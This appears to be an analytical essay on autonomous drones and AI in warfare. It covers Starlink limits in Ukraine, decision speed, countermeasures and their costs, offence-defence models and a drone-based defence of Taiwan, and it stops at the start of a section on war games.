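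Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility. Reuters' sources said the order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Musk said he had restricted only the civilian service, and that SpaceX told Kyiv the fault was technical. *Rubio* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that on 2 December the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished. His statement is hard to reconcile with reports that Ukraine has had access since 2024, unless he meant a newer agreement.

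On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 per cent below the previous month's average, according to figures from an open-source project cited in *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). One commander said his unit lost more than a million dollars' worth of drones that night. But one day is a small sample, and some hits may have gone unrecorded because crews often send strike video over the same links.

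The effect on the ground campaign was much smaller. The satellite link had helped Ukraine retake 277 square kilometres near Lyman that summer, and *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* (Axe, 2026) warned that Russia might now take the land back. Russia had not done so by the end of November, and the front as a whole barely moved. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that Andrii Biletskyi, whose corps led the operation, said the changes affected military operations only briefly. However, a complete loss of satellite service could have done far more damage than this speed limit, since Ukrainian headquarters also depend on the service.

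The kinds of drone that were affected show where autonomy would help. Ukraine could still strike refineries inside Russia because its drones had never used Starlink there. A refinery doesn't move, so a person can enter its coordinates before launch, and the drone needs neither a pilot nor the ability to choose a target. But trucks on a road 100 kilometres behind the front do move, so either a person has to see them or software has to recognise them.

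Interceptor drones have the clearest need for autonomy. Russia's newer jet-powered Shaheds fly faster than the limit, and a Ukrainian interceptor that sped up to catch one lost contact with its operator. Ukraine's prime minister said Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 of these drones in November, twelve times as many as in August. An interceptor that could complete the chase by itself would avoid the limit. Its target would also be easier to recognize than a truck, because few other things in the night sky look like a jet-powered drone. Terminal guidance might be enough if an operator could pick out the target before the chase began.

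### When a faster decision matters

Whether faster decisions win battles depends on how much of an attack's duration is spent deciding. Suppose a drone crew takes two minutes to confirm a truck, an officer takes one minute to approve the attack, and the drone takes twelve minutes to fly 20 kilometres. Removing the officer's approval cuts the total from fifteen minutes to fourteen. Better information often saves more time than a faster decision. Kuragina cites a Ukrainian artilleryman who said that live drone video let his unit open fire within three to five minutes, and that without it crews have to wait for someone to relay coordinates.

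Approval becomes a bottleneck when there are many targets. An officer who spends two minutes on each target can approve 30 an hour. If sensors find 90 an hour, 60 are waiting after the first hour, and the last of those waits another two hours. Three officers could keep up, but at 900 targets an hour the army would need 30. Automating approval therefore saves more time as the number of sensors and weapons grows, and a force with thousands of drones in the air would gain much more from it than the armies now in Ukraine.

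In some fights a person is too slow. A missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives ten seconds after radar detects it three kilometres away. In a battle between two swarms, the machines would probably dodge and attack each other faster than anyone could follow on a screen. Petraeus and Flanagan are very likely right that a side that waited for approval in such fights would lose.

Many officers believe that the faster side wins. Much of this belief comes from John Boyd, an American air force colonel who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle sooner forces its enemy to respond to a situation that has already changed. But Boyd put great weight on orienting, or making sense of what one has observed. If an army misreads the situation, deciding faster only makes it act on the mistake sooner. Two automated forces could also escalate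 a clash before either commander understood it.

### Cheaper prediction, dearer judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that machines cannot simply take over a soldier's decisions. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. When a drone meets a truck, the camera supplies the data, and the prediction is that it is probably an army truck. Judgement covers what the army wants and how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the action is the attack.

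Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, which makes the data and judgement used with them more valuable, just as a fall in a product's price raises the value of the things people use with it. If software finds ninety possible targets where scouts used to find ten, an army needs good data on all ninety and has to decide what each is worth. Good data and clear judgement may both be scarce in war, because the enemy hides, lies and changes plans, and a government may not know exactly what it wants.

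Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies that adopt AI will become more complicated, since they need more people and procedures to manage data and settle disputes over aims. They also conclude that data and judgement will become targets for the enemy. In their abstract in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they therefore expect "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy" rather than rapid robotic wars and decisive shifts in power.

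AI has improved a great deal since they wrote. Current systems can reason about the purpose of an instruction, which software in 2022 mostly could not, so a machine can now do some of the work they reserved for people. Part of their argument still holds, because however well a system reasons, someone has to decide how many of its own soldiers an army will risk to hold a bridge.

The best reply is that a commander can make those judgements before launch, by setting limits on area, time and target. The weapon then keeps its speed because nobody has to approve each attack, and a person has still decided what is worth attacking. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) draws on his flight tests of uncrewed aircraft built to fly alongside crewed fighters to discuss how commanders should respond to unexpected behaviour.

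Armies already work in a similar way with people. Under mission command, an officer explains the purpose of an order and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an American infantry company in 2028 whose squads combine soldiers with autonomous ground vehicles. Soldiers that close to a machine might correct it over a short-range link that is hard to jam, but a formation of drones deep in enemy territory would have no soldiers nearby to do this.

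### Tanks in a corridor

Suppose a commander sends forty autonomous drones to destroy armour in a 20-kilometre-long corridor between four and six in the morning, to stop an enemy battalion from reaching a bridge. The plan has no friendly troops in the area. Jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch. At half past four, a friendly tank company that has broken through ahead of schedule drives into the corridor. Both armies use the T-72, as Russia and Ukraine do.

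The drones' software correctly recognises the tanks as T-72s, in the right place at the right time, and if the formation follows its order literally, it destroys them. Better recognition of tank types would not help, because the mistake is in the order, which no longer fits the situation.

The commander could have told the formation to break off if it met anything the plan did not mention, such as tanks driving away from the bridge. That rule would have saved the company, but an enemy who guessed it could stop the attack by turning a few tanks around.

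A more capable formation might work from the commander's intent, conclude that tanks driving away from the bridge don't threaten it, and look for others. That would be right this time, but the enemy battalion might also drive away from the bridge for a while to cross the river elsewhere. To tell friendly tanks from enemy ones, the formation would need to know about the breakthrough, but the jamming has blocked that news. Friendly tanks could carry radio beacons, but the enemy could jam or imitate them.

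A human officer who had lost contact might make the same mistake, and armies have often fired on their own troops. The machines can sometimes make this mistake and still be worth sending. Suppose a formation destroys eight enemy tanks when the situation matches its orders and ten friendly tanks when it doesn't. If one mission in ten goes wrong, ten missions destroy 72 enemy tanks and ten friendly ones, which a desperate government would probably accept. Losses on the two sides become equal when four missions in nine go wrong.

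An enemy that understands the orders can increase that share, for instance by sending captured tanks ahead of its own or by feeding false reports to the officers who plan the next mission. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected such attacks on data and judgement, and commanders can't warn a formation that has lost contact about the deception.

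## How long an advantage lasts once the enemy adapts

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan beat Armenia in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, using drones that Armenia's air defences could rarely hit. Armenia later fielded better jammers and missiles, and the drones became less effective, but too late to change the result. An advantage can therefore decide a war without lasting for years, as long as it lasts until its owner has won.

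### Hiding and finding

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) make the main sceptical case in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They argue that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since the 1960s, when guided missiles made flying over enemy territory far more dangerous. A radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, which reveals its position, while an aircraft stands out against an empty sky. Drones face much the same dangers as other aircraft, so the side with better sensors, jammers and crews still tends to win.

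They tested this on three wars. In western Libya in 2019–20, the government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones, many of them to Russian-made Pantsir air defences. Turkey then sent it missiles and powerful jammers, which blinded the Pantsirs and let the government's drones fly again. In May 2020 the Pantsir crews switched off their radars, aimed with cameras and began hitting the drones again. In the Syrian province of Idlib, Turkey tracked Syrian soldiers through their mobile phones and struck them with drones and artillery, but lost this advantage when the Syrians stopped using their phones and sent messages on paper.

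In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan flew old, uncrewed An-2 biplanes as bait. When Armenian radars switched on to track them, Azerbaijan destroyed the radars with missiles and loitering munitions. But fog grounded the drones during the battle for the city of Shusha, and about 400 Azerbaijani special forces reached the city on foot and attacked at close range. Azerbaijan also spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia and had Turkish help.

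Calcara and colleagues relied largely on press and open-source reports, and they studied only large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly at medium altitude for many hours. Their evidence clearly shows that enemies adapt, but they may adapt too late. According to the study, air defences in both Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh improved after the campaign had already turned.

The war in Ukraine has since confirmed part of the argument. Large drones have done badly against Russia's air defences, and a Ukrainian pilot quoted in Lawfare put the chance of losing an American Gray Eagle there at 90 per cent. Infantry still fight at close range, and drones have not restored movement to the front. But the study also predicted that drones would favour the stronger side, and small, cheap ones have not clearly done so. Ukraine's uncrewed boats, for example, drove back a much stronger Russian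 fleet.

### Countermeasures against a weapon that picks its own targets

Autonomy helps drones most against jamming. Defenders also commonly rely on a drone's radio signals for early warning, which they lose if it sends none. They can still jam the signals between members of a swarm, and the drones, unable to coordinate, may then all attack the same truck. The Modern War Institute writes that electronic warfare, air defence and deception are keeping pace with improvements in drone autonomy, though this seems more plausible for deception than for jamming.

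Decoys may work better against software than against people. A pilot who sees a plywood tank may notice that it has left no tracks in the mud, a clue that recognition software may miss. Every drone with the same software makes the same mistake, so a decoy that fools one may fool thousands until engineers correct the fault. An enemy that captures a drone and reads its software, as Ukrainian investigators did with the unencrypted Russian computer from Zaporizhzhia, can test decoys against it in a workshop.

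An army can also corrupt the data from which the enemy's software learns. Mandle expects this "data poisoning" to spread as drones become more autonomous. Suppose an army paints a white square on its wrecks and decoys, and enemy engineers label hours of footage of them as not worth attacking. Their software may learn to ignore anything with a white square, and the army can then paint the square on working tanks. This would take months to prepare, and engineers who checked their data carefully might catch it.

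Guns work equally well whether a person or software is steering the drone. Mandle describes Russian soldiers packing rifle cartridges with ball bearings, which rarely did much damage. Mandle also describes a Ukrainian network of phones and microphones on poles that detects approaching drones and directs anti-aircraft gunners. The microphones would also detect a drone that sends no radio signals. Speed is a bigger problem for gunners than autonomy, because a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 40 seconds to cross two kilometres of a gun's range, while one flying at 540 takes about 13.

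A laser needs only electricity to fire, but it has to hold its beam on one drone for several seconds, and rain, fog and smoke weaken the beam. If each drone takes five seconds, a laser can destroy twelve a minute, too few to stop fifty that arrive together. A less powerful beam can blind a drone's camera, which would harm a drone that uses the camera to find its target more than one that flies to coordinates by satellite navigation.

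High-power microwave weapons are better suited to stopping a swarm. They send out a burst of energy that disrupts or burns out electronics, and a wide beam can hit many drones at once, whether or not they have radio links. But their range is short, and the burst can damage the defenders' own equipment. Engineers can also shield a drone's electronics, though this adds some weight and expense.

### Interceptors and jet drones in 2026

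The remaining countermeasure is the interceptor drone, which chases another drone and rams it or explodes beside it. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine began to use interceptors on a large scale this year. Interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March, and by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russian launches then fell noticeably.

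Russia answered with jet-powered Shaheds, which most of the interceptors could not catch. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 launches in June and 1,500 in July. A later comparison by Ukraine's prime minister implies only about 540 in August, so the summer figures are uncertain.

Ukraine has since become better at shooting down Russia's jet-powered drones. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports an interception rate of about 55 per cent for September and the commander-in-chief's estimate of at least 80 per cent for early December. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) give figures for the months between. By contrast, Ukraine can seldom stop Russian ballistic missiles, as *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian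 ballistic missiles in recent months* (NV, 2026) reports.

| Weapon | Period in 2026 | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered Shaheds | September | About 55 per cent | Fenbert |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | October | About 67 per cent | Katola |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | One week in late November | 77 per cent | Vivdych |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | Early December | At least 80 per cent | Fenbert |
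| Other long-range drones, including decoys | One week in late November | 91 per cent | Vivdych |
| Propeller-driven Shaheds | Early December | 95 to 100 per cent | Fenbert |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | September to November | 8 per cent | NV |

All of these rates come from Ukrainian officials or from data they released, and rates over short periods can mislead. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported a rate on 30 September far above that month's average.

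The rates also make the defence look more successful than it has been. About 41 jet drones a day got past it in September, when Russia launched 2,730, and about 36 a day did in the late November week, or 255 in all. Ukraine had halved the share that got through, but Russia was launching many more, so the daily number fell only slightly. Ukraine's F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of the jet drones it destroys, and the commander-in-chief says the fighters' missiles are running short.

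An interceptor would have to chase a Shahed in much the same way if the Shahed chose its own target, though the weapons in this contest are not autonomous.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security gives prices for three American interceptors in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He puts the price of a Shahed drone at 35,000 dollars but notes that some recent estimates are as low as 7,000.

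| Interceptor | Price in dollars | Compared with a 35,000-dollar Shahed | Compared with a 7,000-dollar Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | 4 million | 114 times | 571 times |
| Coyote interceptor | 125,000 | 3.6 times | 18 times |
| Merops interceptor drone | 15,000 | 0.4 times | 2.1 times |

Firing one Patriot missile at each of the roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in October 2025 would have cost 21 billion dollars. If one in three Merops interceptors hit its target, stopping each drone would take three of them, at a total of 45,000 dollars, and stopping all of that month's drones would have cost about 240 million. Russia would have spent between about 37 million and 186 million on the drones, depending on their price. Cheap interceptors therefore make the defence affordable, but the attacker may still spend less.

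A defender should compare the price of a missile with the damage it prevents. Shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot is therefore not the "Pyrrhic victory" Scharre calls it if the drone was about to hit a barracks or a 300-million-dollar aircraft. The size of the stockpile limits the defender more than the price does. By Scharre's count, the United States used about half its Patriot missiles in the 2026 war with Iran and will need years to replace them.

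### Copies of the Shahed

The Shahed also shows how quickly a useful weapon spreads. Iran sold Russia thousands, and Russia has since built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs. Harasym and colleagues describe rapid construction this year at Russia's main Shahed plant, in Tatarstan, and a Chinese state company's delivery of 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fibre. The United States, whose economy is far larger than Iran's, did not unveil its own copy, LUCAS, until July 2025, almost three years after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine.

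Scharre blames the delay on an American defence industry used to building small numbers of expensive weapons. The technology had little to do with it. A Pentagon programme called Replicator, launched in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds.

How long an advantage lasts depends on what the enemy has to change. Zagorodnyuk reports that units in Ukraine alter radio frequencies, software and parts within weeks or even days. After about six months, Ukraine's answer to the jet drones is still incomplete. Building new factories can take years. The capacity to build a million drones could therefore keep an army ahead for much longer than better targeting software, which may give it an advantage for a few weeks.

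Davis calls this race the "Red Queen effect", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. He concludes that no military advantage lasts forever. Mandle adds that countermeasures tend to start late because developers work on the attack first. If so, a new weapon is most dangerous in its first months, and a government that hopes to win a war with such weapons has good reason to keep them secret until it has thousands of them.

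### Whether drones and AI level the field

Scharre argues more broadly that the United States has lost the technological lead it had in the Gulf War and will not regain it. Anyone can buy the parts for cheap drones. Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train them on the output of American models, a method called distillation. He cites an estimate from October 2025 that the best models anyone could download were three months behind the leading models.

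Scharre's main example is the war with Iran. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, yet Iran fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz when he wrote. This is good evidence that a weaker state can now do more damage, but drones caused only part of it. Iranian missiles, not drones, hit the early-warning aircraft and the five tankers that he lists among the most serious American losses.

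Biddle found that in land wars from 1956 to 1992, the average gap between the two sides' military technology was less than three years. If most enemies have similar weapons, the side that uses them better often wins. Britain, for example, invented the aircraft carrier but then fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

An advantage in computing power is less likely to level out as the enemy adapts. Scharre compares computing power to factories in the industrial age and wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. A drone needs only a small computer to recognise a truck, but software that directs thousands of drones and plans the next day's attacks may need large data centres. An enemy with equally good software but less computing power could then run much less of it. Scharre thinks the right policies could stretch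 a three-month lead to eighteen months, which he regards as a small lead in a constant race.

### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Bondar and Mande at CSIS expect a much larger advantage. They write that the country that built the first nuclear weapon was ahead for a generation, and that the first to build orchestration software for autonomous warfare will have "a comparable kind of advantage". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Eric Schmidt has also compared AI's effect on war to that of nuclear weapons, but questions how soon the American military could bring about such a change.

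Bondar and Mande don't explain why the lead would last. Their conclusion seems to hold only if the software is hard to copy, the leader keeps gathering combat data its rivals lack, and an early lead grows with time.

The history of Ukraine's Delta system counts against the idea that the software is hard to copy. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map, and soldiers' needs shaped each addition. Russian theorists recognised Delta as a Ukrainian advantage. Russia is now building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use another system, Glaz/Groza. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) also describes military AI as spreading widely. Yet the American armed forces, despite having plenty of money, still run several overlapping systems that communicate poorly. Getting a large organisation to adopt the software seems harder than writing it, and this could hold back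 an enemy too.

Combat data is a better reason to expect a lasting lead. Davis quotes a Ukrainian developer who wants to train AI on two million hours of drone video, which a country at peace could not easily collect. But both sides in a war can collect data, regardless of which built the software first. Each addition of data also helps less than the last. If the software's error rate halved each time its data grew tenfold, an army with twice its enemy's data would have software that made only about 19 per cent fewer errors. Old footage loses value as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. Gathering data in combat also exposes the weapon to the enemy, as happened when Ukraine obtained drones that Russia was testing.

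Leads have shown little sign of compounding so far. In 2026 the advantage in the air over Ukraine passed from Russia's propeller drones to Ukraine's interceptors, then to Russia's jets, and is now partly moving back to Ukraine. AI that improved its own military software could change this pattern, because a small lead might then produce faster progress. But this would require that the enemy could not obtain similar AI, which is doubtful given the gap of a few months that Scharre describes.

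The nuclear precedent is also weaker than Bondar and Mande suggest. The American monopoly lasted four years, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin. The United States had many more bombs than the Soviet Union well into the 1960s, but it could no longer use them without fear of nuclear retaliation. A single bomb could also destroy a city, whereas orchestration software makes better use of weapons that the enemy can still shoot down, deceive or copy.

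It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a six-month lead could decide a war if the state that held it attacked and won before the enemy caught up. That state would need thousands of weapons ready on the first day, and software that worked against a real enemy despite never having been used in combat.

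## Taking ground or only denying it

A state with a six-month lead in autonomous weapons can conquer a neighbour in that time only if the weapons help its army advance. If they are mainly good at stopping attacks, the lead protects the state but wins it no territory. Strategists call the difficulty of taking territory compared with holding it the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, express it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes a three-billion-dollar army to beat a one-billion-dollar army, the balance is 3 to 1.

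A modest advantage in weapons can win a war quickly when attack is easy. When defence is easy, a weapon can save a country from conquest but leave the war undecided, because the defender can't advance either. Ukrainian drones protect the land Ukraine still holds, but Russian drones also protect Russian troops on the land they have taken.

Writers disagree about whether drones help attackers or defenders more. The American Conservative's *How Drones Are Changing War* (2024) predicted a return to easy conquest, citing Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 and Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. Both attackers faced defenders who were badly prepared for drones, and Hamas held Israeli ground only for days. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone swarms, points out in *Swords and Shields* that autonomy can be added to almost any weapon, so it could help either side. He says defenders might gain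 more because they can prepare the ground to confuse the attacker's machines, and because a weapon that only has to wait can be cheaper than one that has to move.

### Biddle's case against a revolution

Stephen Biddle thinks an army's methods explain more about the outcome of battles than its weapons do. Since 1918, competent armies have survived heavy firepower by spreading out, hiding and using cover. They attack in small groups while supporting fire keeps the defenders from shooting back, and they combine infantry, tanks, artillery and engineers so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Good defenders also keep reserves behind several lines of positions. A new weapon does terrible damage to an army that neglects these methods and much less to one that uses them.

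Biddle applied this to Ukraine in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023). He compared tank losses there with those in the world wars, because many people had taken the heavy losses as a sign that the tank was obsolete.

| Army | Period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it started with |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | First 18 months of the war | More than half each |
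| Germany | 1943 | 113 per cent |
| Germany | 1944 | 122 per cent |
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 109 per cent |
| Soviet Union | 1944 | 80 per cent |
| Britain, at Amiens | Four days in 1918 | 98 per cent |

Shares above 100 per cent are possible because factories built new tanks during the year. Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First, so he saw steady improvement rather than a sudden jump.

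The artillery estimate rests on Ukraine's count of Russian casualties, which is probably too high, but a lower count would strengthen his argument. The tank figures are weaker evidence because a loss rate doesn't measure what the tanks achieved. Crews who hide their tanks from drones will lose fewer of them but also achieve less.

In *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* (Foreign Affairs, January 2024), Biddle attributed the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive mainly to the depth of Russia's defences, with minefields, trenches and reserves like those that had stopped attackers long before drones. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) similarly concluded that year that drones had so far brought an evolution in warfare, aView summarised in CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024). An article in War on the Rocks quotes the historian Jeremy Black on an older parallel: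 "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry".

All of this dates from before drones replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties in Ukraine. Biddle's numbers therefore come from a different mix of weapons than the one now in use, though his explanation could still be right.

### What happens to troops who gather

Zagorodnyuk argues from later evidence that drones have so far favoured defence. With Ukraine's Delta system, the time between spotting and striking a target has fallen to minutes and sometimes seconds. Troops who mass for an attack usually take losses before they meet any enemy ground unit.

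According to the Hoover Institution essay, the result is a zone 20 to 50 kilometres deep in which drones kill anything that moves. The essay reports that a square kilometre of the active front typically has fewer than 200 soldiers, of whom only 10 to 30 are infantry on the line.

Biddle could reply that this is dispersion and concealment, as in 1918. But as Davis's "mass effect" implies, soldiers this scattered can't easily take and hold ground, a drawback that Biddle's casualty figures don't measure.

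Ukraine's attack on Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 is a useful test because both armies already had many drones. Ukrainian columns crossed a thinly defended border and, by Ukraine's account, took about 1,000 square kilometres in a week. Russia then brought up reserves and had retaken nearly all of it by the following spring. This fits Biddle's theory well, since the attack moved quickly through a shallow defence and stopped when it met a deeper one. Zagorodnyuk's theory fits the rest of the front, where drones now let a few scattered soldiers defend ground that once needed many more. In both accounts, an attacker needs a weak spot, and drones have left fewer of them.

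### When more machines help the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to weak spots when both sides have more of everything. In their model, the attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its force of D machines evenly. Crowding limits how many machines the attacker can use at one point, and the attacker loses B machines for each defending machine in its way. If it sends *a* machines to a point, the number that get through is:

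*a* − B × D/N

The result can't go below zero, and the attacker's total is the sum of what gets through at every point it strikes. The table below uses the values Garfinkel and Dafoe chose for their graphs, ten points and a B of 2, with room for 1,000 attacking machines at each point.

| Machines on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
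| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 500 | 0 |

As both sides add machines, the attacker benefits at first because it can concentrate them where the defence is thin. But at 5,000 a side, the defender has enough machines at every point to stop as many as the attacker can fit there.

With missiles, by contrast, adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors always helps the attacker, because a ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors. If each interceptor stops an incoming missile 80 per cent of the time, 20 missiles get through when 100 face 100 interceptors, and 200 get through when 1,000 face 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible but far from certain that drones could form such a wall, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

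*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) argues that changes in quantity are at least easier to forecast than new kinds of weapon. That is true only if the rest of the model holds, and surveillance drones undermine one of its main assumptions. The attacker's early advantage comes from surprise, and if the defender can see machines gathering at one point and fly its own over from the next point, that advantage may disappear at much lower numbers than in the table. But the model has only one round of fighting, so it leaves out an attacker who can lose the first three waves and keep attacking.

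### Clearing, occupying and policing

An army that breaks through still has to clear the ground, hold it and govern the people who live there. Flying drones are poorly suited to these tasks. They can chase soldiers into a cellar, but the soldiers can wait there until the drones' batteries run down.

Ground robots are more promising. The Hoover Institution essay puts the price of a typical Ukrainian one at about 24,000 dollars and reports that armies increasingly use armed robots to take and hold ground. It also cites a claim by the robot makers' association, which has an interest in promoting them, that a brigade can buy 77 for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle. In July 2026, according to PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, a Ukrainian brigade announced that an uncrewed boat had put a robot with a machine gun ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The announcement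 is evidence that such a landing is possible, but it does not establish that the robot achieved much afterwards.

PoliticsGeo also describes an attempt to rescue a wounded soldier in autumn 2025 that took seven robots, because mines, drones and gunfire destroyed the first six. Russia's Uran-9, a much larger robot that Kallenborn discusses, did badly in Syria. It had trouble detecting enemies more than two kilometres away, couldn't use its weapons while moving and often lost its radio link.

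Autonomy would solve the last of these problems and help with the first. A robot that needs no link could keep fighting inside a building or behind a hill. But autonomy wouldn't get it over rubble, up a staircase or through a minefield, and somebody would still have to bring it ammunition and fresh batteries. To clear a trench without killing everyone in it, a robot would also have to recognise a surrender and take prisoners.

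Policing needs the most people. A rule of thumb in American counter-insurgency doctrine is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or about 460,000 for Taiwan's 23 million people. The rule is crude, and cameras and AI could let fewer people watch a population, especially if the occupier cared little about civilians. Today's AI systems can also translate, question people and check documents. But searching a house or arresting someone still requires a person, or a robot far more capable than today's. In the near future, autonomous weapons could help an invader reach a capital without giving it the means to run the country.

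### An invasion across the Taiwan Strait

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out force. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) describes an invasion that would begin with thousands of air and missile strikes. A fleet would then have to cross about 170 kilometres of water and unload troops on one of the few suitable beaches. The paper cites an estimate that China's navy can land about 19,000 troops in a single trip. Landing as many troops as the Allies did in Normandy on the first day, about 156,000, would take more than eight trips.

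This is a much harder attack than any in Ukraine, and it favors the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. With three possible landing areas instead of ten, the defender in the example above needs only 1,500 machines to have 500 at each. Once they are in place, a larger attacking force doesn't help in a single round, because only so much of it can reach the beach at once. China would respond by sending more waves and bombarding the defenders between them.

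Garfinkel and Dafoe use Normandy to make the same point about numbers. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so Germany had to spread its troops thinly. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have guarded every likely site.

### The Hellscape plan

American commanders in the Pacific had begun using the word "hellscape" for a strait full of uncrewed weapons by early 2024, when The American Conservative quoted Admiral John Aquilino on the idea. His successor, Samuel Paparo, made the word famous that June. Paparo wanted drones to make the crossing miserable for the Chinese fleet and buy time for other American forces to arrive.

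Pettyjohn and Campbell turn this into a four-layer plan for Taiwan to defend itself. They reason that American drones would have to come from far away, which would make them expensive and therefore few, while Taiwan could use cheap ones from its own shore.

| Distance from the beach | Main weapons | Who or what picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range drones, drone boats, underwater vehicles, cruise missiles | Mostly the weapon |
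| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, attack drones, missiles that circle and wait for aircraft | Partly the weapon |
| Last 5 km | FPV drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Mostly a person, with terminal guidance on the drones |
| On the beach | Mines, FPV drones, anti-tank missiles, armed ground robots | Mostly a person |

Only the outer part of the plan depends on autonomous weapons. Taiwan expects to lose its satellite links and navigation signals early, so nobody could follow individual ships 60 kilometres out. The weapons would head for the fleet's rough position and attack any ship their own sensors found. An underwater vehicle might count the ships passing overhead and wait for a later one, because escorts tend to go first.

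Recognising a ship at sea is much easier than recognising a truck under trees, but deception is still possible. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to mix militia boats into the fleet with reflectors and false heat sources, and a weapon that attacks any ship will often attack those. They accept wasting some weapons this way because such a weapon doesn't need a radio link.

Close to shore, soldiers can see the landing craft and guide weapons by eye. A wave of about 20 craft would take some ten minutes to cover the last five kilometres. Terminal guidance would help against any jammers the landing force carried.

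### How many ships the drones would stop

Pettyjohn and Campbell calculated that one raid on the outer part of the fleet, using 100 long-range Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, might damage about ten ships. The drones alone might hit two or three.

So most of the damage depends on adding the missiles, though the drones help them by drawing fire. China has more than 140 major warships, apart from its transports. The Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan* puts Taiwan's recent Harpoon purchase at 400 missiles. That is enough for eight such raids, which would damage about 80 ships at best, if every launcher survived and no two weapons hit the same ship. Damaging 80 ships with drones alone would take roughly 3,200 drones at that rate. Taiwan could perhaps afford that many, and a damaged transport may be out of action for days when the invasion can least spare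 it. But these damage figures rest on estimated hit rates against defences that no drone has ever faced.

Taiwan also doesn't have the drones yet. Pettyjohn and Campbell put its output at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a target of 180,000 by 2028. In July 2026, an American diplomat urged Taiwan to build more (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict, US diplomat says*). In September, Taiwan's forces held their first joint exercise with several types of attack drone (The Straits Times, 2026, *Taiwan holds first joint drill using multiple attack drones in modernisation push*). In December, *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) described plans for a ring of drones in the air, on the water and underwater.

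Wes Hutto, writing for the Modern War Institute, doubts that Taiwan will follow through. Its armed forces like fighter jets and submarines partly because sovereign states are expected to have them, and its main parties disagree about how serious the Chinese threat is. He also fears that the preparations would turn the island into an armed camp. September's exercise suggests the military is more willing to change than he thinks, though one exercise falls far short of fielding tens of thousands of weapons and training crews to use them.

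### The war games

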